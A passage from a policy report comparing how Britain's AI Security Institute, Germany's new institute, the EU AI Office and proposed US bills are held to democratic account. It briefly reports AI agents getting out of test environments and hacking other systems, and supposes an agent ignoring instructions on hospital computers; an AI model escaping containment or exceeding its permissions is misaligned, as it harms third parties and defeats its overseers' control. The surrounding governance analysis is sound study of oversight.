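The summer's incidents increased the pressure. On September 4 Onwurah asked Narayan whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which called for a new oversight body "with teeth" and regulation of the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026). Narayan (2026) told Byrne on September 23 that ministers were keeping the "full range of potential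 interventions under consideration". To explain the government's approach, he enclosed an article he had written for the Times. The government's reply to the committee's report was due by November 14 but had not appeared by November 17.

After the October hearing, Byrne said that senior officials had admitted the government had "still not decided how or when it will act" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)). His committee, which had taken on innovation and science after the merger, published its findings on November 18. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI's expertise but concludes that it "is not a regulator" and that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The ten gaps it lists include the lack of powers to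 access models, require incident reports and halt a deployment. The committee also found that nobody had defined which risks are acceptable. It believes the government should make those decisions, informed by research and accountable to Parliament.

Twelve days later Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of select committee chairs. He read aloud parts of a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) and published it that afternoon. AISI believed, with much uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham then set out four principles, which are reproduced in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). People must stay in control of AI at every level. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents rapidly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers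 manage the risks, possibly from inside the laboratories. Governments should aim to get the most benefit from AI while closing down the dangers. He presented the principles as the start of an international conversation for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, not as a bill.

### Plenty of questions and no vote

This activity counts against the claim that routine security work escapes democratic debate. Since the renaming, at least four committees have discussed AISI or its powers with ministers. Its director has testified, and the prime minister published its warning within a day of receiving it. None of this depended on a leak, unlike the debates on phone records and German foreign surveillance. AISI has also told the public that it is worried, which is hard to reconcile with a theory about quiet administration.

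The other reading is that members could question ministers' decisions but not block them. They learned of the new name, the criminal misuse team and the change of department after ministers had decided. Parliament approves the department's budget each year, but AISI is a tiny part of it, and no one expects the Commons to reject a whole department's spending over one institute. On Bovens's definition, Parliament has made AISI and its ministers explain themselves and has passed judgement on their answers, but it has not imposed any identifiable consequence.

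The second reading is closer to the truth about control, but it is weaker evidence about security than it seems. AISI also had no statutory basis when it was called the AI Safety Institute. Ministers publicly declined to legislate when asked directly, and their reasons, such as the expertise of existing regulators and the need to adopt AI quickly, had little to do with secrecy. Members have had no vote mainly because the government controls most of the Commons timetable and has not brought a bill, a problem that also affects areas such as housing and social care. Security has a narrower effect, accounting for the gap between the two kinds of committee and the stronger exemption from freedom-of-information law.

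Parliament may also have had some influence. Between February and November the government moved from seeing no reason to reform AISI to calling for independent checks on developers. Byrne thought Burnham's principles echoed his own committee's report. Burnham credited AISI, other leaders and conversations with the AI companies, some of which had told him intervention was needed. He was also speaking three days after an AI-enabled attack on the benefits department's systems, according to the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026). With so many causes, it would be rash to give the committees much of the credit.

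### A regulator that has to consult

British law has no general equivalent of notice-and-comment rulemaking, but Parliament often writes a duty to consult into the statute that creates a regulator's power. Ofcom, the communications regulator, is the nearest example. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, it issues codes of practice on how internet platforms should deal with illegal content. It must first consult experts and people who represent users, children and victims of online crime, among others. The secretary of state then lays the draft before Parliament, and either House has 40 days to reject it. Ministers can also, in exceptional cases, direct Ofcom to change a draft for reasons of national security.

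| Question | AISI | Ofcom's online safety codes |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides, and under what law? | Ministers set its task, under no statute of its own; developers decide on release | Ofcom, under the 2023 act |
| What does the body publish? | Research, some test results, and its findings on its own incident | Draft codes, final codes and its reasons |
| Who may comment beforehand? | Nobody has a right to; developers discuss results with it | Anyone, including groups that Ofcom must consult |
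| What do legislators learn, and when? | The renaming ten days afterwards; a good deal since, through answers and hearings | The whole code before it takes effect |
| Who can review the decision? | Select committees and auditors; courts have little to review | Courts and select committees |
| What can force a change? | A minister, a developer that withdraws, or a new statute | A vote in either House or a court ruling |

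Consultation made Ofcom slow. It published its first draft codes on illegal content in November 2023, and platforms had to comply from March 2025. AI changes a lot in sixteen months, so an institute that had to consult on every test would soon be testing for outdated risks.

AISI doesn't need a duty to consult on its research, any more than a university laboratory does. That would change if ministers gave it the power to hold back a model, because somebody would then have to decide how much danger is acceptable. Hospitals, banks and software developers have as much right to be heard on that question as Anthropic does.

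## Germany's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Office

Germany copied much of Britain's design for testing frontier models, including the lack of a founding statute. On June 8, 2026, its National Security Council, a committee of ministers that meets in secret, decided to create an AI Safety and Security Institute. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, enforces a law, the AI Act. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, passed it in 2024 after three years of argument. Both arrangements apply in Germany, where one agency works under both.

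### A decision by a secret council

The federal cabinet created the council on August 27, 2025. The head of the chancellor's office wrote to the Bundestag the next day, in a letter published as the Bundesregierung's *Einsetzung des Kabinettausschusses Nationaler Sicherheitsrat und Geschäftsordnung des Nationalen Sicherheitsrates* (2025). Because the council is a cabinet committee, the government could set it up without a law. It took over arms-export decisions from an older security council and kept that body's secrecy. Braun, in *Nationaler Sicherheitsrat wird wie Vorgänger-Gremium geheim tagen*, quotes government spokesman Stefan Kornelius as confirming that the new council would deliberate and decide in secret.

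The government did publish the National Security Council's rules. Under the version issued in February (Bundesregierung, 2026), a Chancellery staff unit prepares the council's papers with the ministries, and the chair may restrict them to the ministers who sit on the council. In *Den Nationalen Sicherheitsrat auf Strategieentwicklung ausrichten*, a policy paper written as the new government took office, Müller-Hennig had wanted the council to have a statutory basis and a formal link to parliament.

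The Bundestag can still ask what the council decided. In 2014 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government must tell members, on request, which arms exports had the older council's final approval, but may keep the council's discussions secret. If the same reasoning applies to AI, members can demand to know what was decided, but not which alternatives ministers rejected.

Kornelius announced the institute the same evening, together with a review of the laws that secure supplies in a crisis, according to osna.fm's *Germany Establishes AI Security Institute to Analyze Advanced Models*. The announcement was so short that it caused confusion. Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reported that the institute itself would review the crisis laws, probably conflating the two decisions. The lawyers Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026),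 in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, could write only that the decision "seems to refer mainly" to the cybersecurity problems that advanced models pose for Germany.

### An institute made from two agencies

The institute is not yet a separate legal entity. Invest in Berlin describes it as a joint project of the digital and interior ministries, built around two existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the national cybersecurity authority, handles security, and the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, handles safety. Neither is an intelligence agency. The institute will assess what advanced models can do, advise the government and work with its foreign counterparts, but it will not regulate anyone.

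Ministers could start this way without asking the Bundestag for a law, because the German constitution requires a federal statute to create a new independent federal authority but not to make two existing ones work together. The government said in July that it could not yet detail the long-term legal structure. By early August, according to Pralle and colleagues, the digital ministry was reportedly confirming that the core was already at work. The formal announcement followed on August 31, when the institute opened in Berlin without a photo call, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026).

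Germany has not published a budget for the institute. Outside proposals range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, similar to the £66 million Britain's institute gets. According to dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026), Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger cited the British institute as the model and promised "top expertise". Such expertise will be hard to hire on ordinary German public-sector pay.

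Partly for that reason, Pralle and colleagues favour a limited company owned entirely by the federal government. Their example is SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation, which is such a company and is allowed by statute to pay more than the civil service when there are compelling reasons. They argue that democratic accountability would survive because the government, as sole shareholder, would appoint the director, could issue instructions and would have a right to information. But these powers would all belong to the government, and the Bundestag would still have to go through a minister. It could do so by asking questions, since the Constitutional Court held in 2017, in a case about the railway company Deutsche Bahn, that the government must answer parliamentary questions about companies the state owns.

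The choice of legal form also affects whether the Bundestag gets a vote, because a new authority would need a law, while a company can start without one. A June 2026 position paper from Bitkom, the digital industry's association, asks for a statute, but for other sensible reasons, which are to exempt the institute from pay limits and later give it access to classified material. If ministers bring such a bill, members could add a duty to publish an annual report or brief a committee. The institute has neither duty now.

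### What the Bundestag asked

German opposition parties have a strong tool in the *Kleine Anfrage*, a set of written questions that any parliamentary group can send to the government, which must answer in writing. The far-right AfD, the largest opposition party, used it in 2025 to ask about AI systems acting on their own and about oversight of safety research. The Bundesregierung's *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* (2025) contains the reply. The Bundestag's *AfD fragt nach Risiken und Grenzen großer KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026) reports another set in October 2026, prompted by the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find software flaws.

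The government's answers about the institute have contained little. On October 27, the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) summarised an answer in which the government said it had no concrete plans yet for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding. This was more than four months after the council's decision and about two months after the institute opened. Wählisch (2026) had made a similar complaint in September in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, writing that the government had yet to settle many of the questions that would determine what the institute could accomplish. This looks more like indecision than concealment. But members cannot object to plans the government has not made, and meanwhile the institute is taking on partners and forming habits that will be hard to change later.

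Industry took part earlier. On May 7, a month before the decision, an AI industry association sent members of the Bundestag and several ministries a two-page paper calling for an institute. OpenAI registered its support in August, in Lobbyregister's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026). People outside government know about both because German law requires lobbyists to report such efforts in a public register. The association's entry in the Lobbyregister (2026) is dated June 29, three weeks after ministers had decided, so outsiders could use it to trace the lobbying but not to respond before the decision.

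Germany has a gap between committees similar to Britain's. The Bundestag's intelligence oversight panel covers the three federal intelligence services but not the BSI or the Bundesnetzagentur. The committees for digital and home affairs can summon the responsible ministers, but they are not set up to examine secret files routinely. The gap matters little while the institute has no access to classified material, but it would grow if the institute got the access Bitkom proposes.

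A bill to carry out the AI Act in Germany went through the Bundestag in the same week. The committee report on the bill, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), appeared two days after the council met. The government's draft, which the Bundestag had printed, set out the costs and gave the Bundesnetzagentur 33.2 posts for its new work. Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026) announced the vote for the following evening. By July 29 the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) was describing its new role as national coordinator and as supervisor of previously unregulated product sectors. Members could therefore debate the staffing for enforcing the Act, but the same agency's work for the institute began without a published staffing plan.

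Some of that difference is reasonable, since the Act lets officials give companies orders and the institute only studies models. Pralle and colleagues worry about mixing the two roles. A developer might refuse to share an unreleased model if the Bundesnetzagentur could use what it learned to ask Brussels for enforcement. They suggest that the institute pass the two agencies only general findings that name no developer. That would probably get the institute better access, but German officials who found a specific danger could not easily tell the regulator with the power to act.

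### How outsiders helped write the code

That power belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which has assigned the work to its AI Office. The office is part of the Commission, not an independent agency, so the commissioners who decide whether to fine an American developer also deal with Washington on trade. Its authority comes from the AI Act, which imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models and stricter ones where a model carries "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 computational operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission must publish a list of the models it considers covered. Under the American order of June 2026, both the threshold and the names of covered models are secret.

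The Act states the stricter duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, in general terms, and a code of practice gives the details. Developers may show that they comply by signing the code or by other adequate means. The AI Office invited outsiders to help write it in 2024, and nearly 1,000 people joined the opening meeting that September. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led four working groups. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, took written comments from participants on each, and finished in July 2025, about two months late.

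Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, criticized the process in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025). They found that model developers got their own workshops with the chairs, while many other participants were limited to large online meetings where they could vote for each other's questions. This partly follows from the Act, which gives developers the leading role in drafting codes and lets civil society and academics "support the process". Developers also know best how their models are trained and tested. But they were negotiating the terms of their own supervision, which is a good reason to give critics equal time with the chairs.

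It is harder to show what the companies won. The first two drafts required developers of the most powerful models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, and the third made this assessment optional. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that officials were narrowing it. The final code kept outside evaluation and incident reporting, which companies had tried to weaken, and Meta refused to sign it. Meta's refusal suggests that the industry did not simply write the code, though a company can also refuse in the hope of better terms.

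The chairs published every draft, so anyone could see discrimination move from one list to the other and complain before the text was final. The European procedure is weaker than notice and comment in that nobody had to answer each significant objection in a form that a court could review. Parliament also had no vote on the code.

### What the Commission can do to a developer

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to reduce a risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

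Before ordering a measure, the Commission must state its grounds and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond, with an exception for urgent cases. Anthropic, by contrast, got no hearing before the June export letter. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings. The Commission can also settle a case by making a developer's promises legally binding.

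A company has two months to ask the EU's courts to annul a decision, and the judges may cancel, reduce or raise a fine. Outsiders face a barrier much like American standing rules, because they must show that a decision concerns them directly and individually. But Parliament, the Council and any member state can challenge the Commission's legal acts without showing that they were harmed themselves. Parliament and the Council can also each veto a change to the 10^25 threshold, normally within three months, while Congress has no such veto over the NSA director's threshold.

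The public sees much less of individual cases. Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter send the AI Office detailed reports on their models, but they only have to publish summaries, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks. EU citizens and residents can request the Commission's documents under a 2001 regulation, but the Commission may refuse to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. These limits are narrower than classification, because an applicant can take a refusal to the European Ombudsman or to court, but they may still keep most test results private for years.

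### What the Act leaves to member states

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. EU treaties leave national security to each member state. Because of the word "exclusively", the exclusion covers a targeting system built only for the German army but not a chatbot that the army and a bank both buy. The developer of a general-purpose model on the open market keeps its duties under the Act even if an intelligence service is one of its customers.

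The exclusion still removes the Act's safeguards from the uses that citizens are least able to observe. National law has to provide for the publication, complaints and review that the Act would otherwise require. The Act may also not cover some risks that an institute like Germany's could examine. Pralle and colleagues note that it defines systemic risk by its effect on the whole EU market, so a danger to one country's power grid might not qualify. They also want the German institute to examine specialised models outside the Act's general-purpose category, such as models that process genetic code and could help someone design a pathogen.

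A government might stretch the exclusion by calling an ordinary control on a company a security measure. The EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in 2020, holding that governments that made telecoms companies keep customers' data could not escape EU privacy law merely by citing national security. That precedent would help a developer that received a German version of the American export letter, though no court has applied it to the AI Act.

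### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission soon faced a difficult case under its new powers when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, it had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, 2026), citing Euronews. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. At that point, no one had found that either company had broken the law.

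Some lawyers argue that the Commission cannot act because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that attacks somebody else's computer is clearly operating outside the laboratory. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accident fits that definition poorly. The Commission has a better argument in the Act's preamble, which states that developers should manage systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle. Its position would be stronger still if the agents ran on models already on the market.

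If the lawyers are right, the Act has a large gap in its coverage of the period before release, when many of the worst accidents could happen. The German institute could not fill this gap because it depends on developers' consent. Filling it would require new legislation.

### Openness in rules and in cases

| Question | German institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides, and under what law? | The National Security Council created it and two ministries run it, without a statute of its own | The Commission, under the AI Act |
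| What does the body publish? | Its general tasks and location; no budget or long-term plan | Draft and final codes; little about individual developers |
| Who may comment beforehand? | Nobody has a right to; industry sent papers | Registered participants on the code; a developer before a measure against it |
| What do legislators learn, and when? | The decision the same evening, then brief written answers | The whole Act, which Parliament amended and passed; much less about single cases |
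| Who can review the decision? | Bundestag committees and federal auditors; courts have little to review | The EU courts, auditors and the Ombudsman |
| What can force a change? | Ministers, or the Bundestag by statute or through the budget | A court ruling, a new EU law, or a veto on a new threshold |

The AI Office has been more open in practice about making rules. Outsiders read its drafts, saw what changed and could protest before the rules were final, which nobody could do with the American framework or the German council's decision. So far it has not been visibly more open about how it handles particular companies, and the public learned of the questions to Anthropic and OpenAI from journalists.

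Some of this secrecy is normal. Few regulators announce every request for information, and a premature announcement can damage a company that did nothing wrong. The powers were also only four months old in early December, too short a time to judge how the Commission will use them. A better comparison will be possible once the Commission closes a case. The company will then get written reasons and can go to court. But unlike the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, the AI Act itself does not oblige the Commission to publish its decision.

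## Bills and proposals to put AI security powers under public control

The European Commission must normally state its grounds and hear the developer before it restricts a model. No American statute sets out comparable steps for frontier models, though members of Congress proposed several in the second half of 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give Homeland Security a shutdown power.

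None of these bills is law. Any that are not enacted before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Their wording still matters because the next Congress will probably work from it.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed text is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists that version as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan's revision followed in November.

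Section 8 of the July text would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The secretary can begin with a provisional order of up to 45 days. A final order needs a written finding with the facts and main reasons behind it. It expires after 90 days, but the secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time.

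Every order must state the conditions for ending it, and the secretary must lift it once the developer meets them. Four congressional committees get a copy within three days. The developer can ask for a hearing, where the secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. The secretary must publish final orders, with redactions, and the federal district court in Washington can set them aside as arbitrary. Export-control law rules out that kind of court review.

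Had these duties applied to the June 2026 letter that took two Anthropic models offline, Commerce would have had to tell Anthropic at the start how to get its models back, and the committees would have had the reasons by June 15. Under the provision on courts, however, no court could review a provisional order until a final order had followed it, except on constitutional grounds. The June restrictions lasted 18 days, so Commerce could have imposed and lifted them by provisional order without court review on other grounds. It would have had to publish its reasons for lifting the restrictions, but not the order.

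The bill's wording leaves officials other ways around the safeguards. The secretary must prepare a technical assessment only if Commerce has published assessment methods, so a secretary who publishes none avoids the duty. The bill also makes section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick cited a different danger in his letter, that foreign military intelligence might use the models. Commerce could send a similar letter and argue that the clause does not apply. Extending the clause to every national security ground would prevent this, though Commerce could fairly reply that it needs export controls against buyers such as the GRU.

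The bill lets officials act first and justify the order later, which largely answers another objection they might raise, that they cannot judge a new model within a fixed period. A more serious problem is that time limits can become a formality, as they did when a board of executive officials kept ratifying TSA's pipeline directives. The FRONTIER Act requires more than a board's vote, because a court can check each new finding. The strength of that check depends on the judges, and the D.C. Circuit deferred heavily to the Pentagon in Anthropic's case.

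### Private verifiers and a regulator in one line

The July bill requires notice and comment for every regulation issued under it, and three sets of rules would be due within 180 days. Mark and Scher estimate that an ordinary significant rule takes longer than that, so the regulator would either miss the deadline or look for a reason to skip public comment.

The regulator would also have to hire its staff in that time. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill gives major duties to an office it hardly establishes. The new under secretary for AI security appears in one line of the definitions, under which the commerce secretary makes the appointment. The Senate therefore could not question or reject the nominee.

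The bill would leave one of its most important judgements to private organisations. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months. The verifier would assess whether the developer has reduced the danger enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. In effect, the verifier would decide how much danger the public should accept. Outsiders could comment on the licensing rules but not on that judgement, though they would see a redacted report, which is more than they see of the NSA's test.

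The developer chooses and pays its verifier, which encourages leniency. The bill includes conflict-of-interest rules, lets the under secretary revoke licences, and requires GAO to report annually on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry. But it also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct, which removes one reason to be strict. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised a similar problem with another proposed framework and suggested that, with roughly five frontier laboratories, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. That seems right for such a small market, since a verifier that offends one client could lose about a fifth of its possible customers.

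The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The under secretary could raise that figure but not lower it, so Chaudhry's warning about fixed thresholds applies more strongly to this bill than to the 2024 reporting plan.

Transformer reports that Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. It would therefore do more to make officials explain why they blocked a model than to define in advance which models are too dangerous.

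### A shutdown power for Homeland Security

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is another House bill from July, introduced by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical means to restrict or shut down their systems. The homeland security secretary, acting through CISA, could order a company to use those means. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto the order.

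In the press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors describe a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the bill, officials could act only after a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing, so alarming test results would not be enough. But the incident need not be catastrophic. An AI agent that ignored an instruction while working on a hospital's computers might qualify even if nobody was hurt. In that case, the main limit on the secretary would be the requirement that the response be "proportionate".

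The Kill Switch Act would require a report to Congress on each order but sets no deadline for it. Homeland Security would not have to publish the order, which would have no expiry date and so might last indefinitely. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request would count as refused if the secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit at any time in the first 60 days. By contrast, a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would expire but might never reach a judge. Congress could combine the FRONTIER Act's expiry date with the Kill Switch Act's early judicial review.

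Neither bill makes the emergency power itself expire, though an expiry date like the one on section 215 would be easy to add.

The Kill Switch Act would require CISA to write rules within 90 days on which companies the act covers and what they must be able to shut down. The bill doesn't exempt these rules from the APA's notice-and-comment procedure. But CISA would probably claim good cause to skip the comment period, because 90 days is short and it is already more than a year late with its cyber incident rule.

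CISA may still be a reasonable choice, because switching off a widely used model could disrupt hospitals or power companies, and CISA already works with them. The bill requires officials to consider that risk when they write the rules. Each order should still include written reasons and an end date, which the bill does not require.

### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Transformer reports that it would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities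 grow. Most of these measures would start after 18 months.

The main drawback of an approval system is that officials would have to decide about safe models as well as dangerous ones. But this would also help accountability, because if officials cleared a model that later caused a disaster, Congress could ask the office responsible why it cleared the model. Under Order 14409, the NSA could examine a model and let it pass without the public ever finding out.

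Because the regulator would sit in a civilian department, the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) would apply unless Congress wrote an exemption. The regulator would generally have to take public comment on its rules, and a developer could challenge a refusal as arbitrary. The APA does not require time limits on powers or regular reports to Congress, so sponsors have to write them into the bill.

The biggest practical difficulty is testing capacity. The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology examined would make evaluation by CAISI compulsory, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if the testers could keep up. Without a deadline, a centre with a budget of $10 million might delay harmless models for months. Any approval law would have to provide a much larger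 budget as well as legal powers.

Evaluators who work inside a company learn more than visitors do, but they may come to see problems as the company sees them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at nuclear plants, moves them between sites for this reason. Rotation would be harder in AI because there are so few companies, and evaluators might also hope to work for the company they are judging.

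Other bills would place the testing elsewhere. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, for compulsory testing in the Energy Department. The department's nuclear weapons laboratories have scientists with security clearances, so it could handle secret material without putting an intelligence agency in charge of evaluation. A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would instead establish Commerce's testing centre within NIST by statute. That would make it harder to move the centre's managers to the White House by an informal request. The statute would also have to require publication to prevent another order to stop publishing.

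### Frameworks and audits in three states

State legislatures have moved faster than Congress. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus in the states and abroad that developers should have to publish the safety frameworks they follow. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes this approach and also protects whistleblowers. TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025) explains that companies also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and that the attorney general can seek civil penalties.

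New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, requires annual independent audits from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

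| Question | FRONTIER Act, July text | AI Kill Switch Act | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides, and under what law? | The commerce secretary, under a law written for the task | The homeland security secretary, also under a new law | Developers decide on release; state officials enforce reporting duties |
| What does the body publish? | Final orders and decisions to lift an order, with redactions; developers publish verifiers' reports | Voluntary shutdown standards; no duty to publish orders | Developers publish their frameworks |
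| Who may comment beforehand? | Anyone on rules; the developer on an order, unless it is urgent | Anyone on rules, unless CISA claims an exception; nobody on orders | Nobody has a right to comment on a developer's framework |
| What do legislators learn, and when? | Each order within three days, and a report twice a year | Each order, with no deadline | The law itself before they vote; then what developers publish |
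| Who can review the decision? | A district court, but only after a final order | The D.C. Circuit, immediately | State courts, if officials sue |
| What can force a change? | Expiry, a court ruling, or meeting the order's conditions | A court ruling, or the secretary | A penalty or a new statute |

The state laws mainly hold companies to standards they wrote themselves. An Illinois auditor can find that a developer broke its own promises, but a developer can comply by promising little. States also cannot make the NSA explain its threshold. Still, researchers can compare published frameworks with a federal decision, and a company that must publish its safety tests is less able to avoid scrutiny when officials keep their own tests secret.

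The July FRONTIER Act would have displaced much of this. Its sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), lists all three state laws as targets of a clause barring new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Scott Peters, a California Democrat who backed the bill, defended uniform standards over a patchwork of fifty states' rules. One set of forms would be cheaper for developers, but the states would have lost existing laws in exchange for federal rules that officials might not finish on time.

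Preemption had already been a problem for an earlier draft by the same sponsors, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft's three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought the ban would make it do more harm than good. The July text covered fewer subjects but dropped the time limit. According to Transformer, none of the three major proposals now overrides stronger state laws.

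The July bill also does too little for whistleblowers. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that they had no way to report violations. The bill does let any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident, but it offers no protection against dismissal. Much of what the public knows about American AI testing came from unnamed officials and leaked documents, so a law that relies on honest reporting should protect the people who report.

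### Votes, cleared experts and delayed publication

Neither the July FRONTIER Act nor the Kill Switch Act would change the classified test that Order 14409 assigned to the NSA. Some broader proposals would cover the intelligence agencies. One, from the Institute for Law & AI, would require legislative approval for major government deployments of AI. This would give legislators a chance to refuse, which routine security work supposedly doesn't offer.

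It matters whether Congress must approve a deployment or only has a chance to stop it. Presidents notify Congress of large arms sales, which go ahead unless both chambers pass a resolution against them. The president can veto that resolution, and Congress has never blocked a sale this way. Requiring approval would make the executive responsible for winning Congress's support.

Members of Congress would often be voting on technology they did not understand, and Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. A software update can also change what a system does after the vote. If the system were classified, most members would be approving something they could not discuss, as happened with section 215. Approval would work best for a short list of uses that members can judge without technical details, such as letting AI select targets or monitor Americans. Requiring a vote on every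 large contract would be slow and would probably become a formality.

Outside reviewers with security clearances could check the parts of a test that the public cannot see. They might find that a benchmark measures old attacks, or that officials set the threshold so high that no model would reach it. Each additional reader makes a leak more likely, but a panel of five or six adds little to the number of officials and contractors who already have access.

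Capture is a greater danger here than leaks. The agency usually controls the clearances, so it could choose sympathetic reviewers or remove difficult ones. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. Kniep and colleagues' account of intelligence oversight suggests that reviewers may also come to regard protecting secrets as part of their job. GAO, rather than the agency, could choose the panel, and a statute could require an unclassified conclusion, even if only a page long.

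Officials could also publish more after a delay. The standard American rule generally declassifies records automatically after 25 years, which is too late to be useful for AI. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it in public. A year might be enough for many AI test results, since developers will usually have replaced the model by then.

Publishing everything after a year would not be safe, because people can keep using an open model for years and a test task may reveal what an agency knows about a foreign hacking group. Officials could release the threshold, the reasons and the names of designated models on a fixed date, and hold back individual tasks until they retire them. They would certainly ask for extensions, so each one should require a written explanation to a congressional committee. Publication a year later would come too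 late to help a company whose model was wrongly restricted or a hospital attacked with a model that was wrongly cleared, but it would let outside researchers find mistakes in the test while the government was using a later version of it.
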